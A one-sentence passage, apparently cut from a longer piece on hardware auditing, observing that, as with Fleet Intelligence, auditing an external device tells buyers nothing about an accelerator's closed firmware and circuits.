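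As with Fleet Intelligence, buyers who audited the external device would still know nothing more about the accelerator's closed firmware and circuits.
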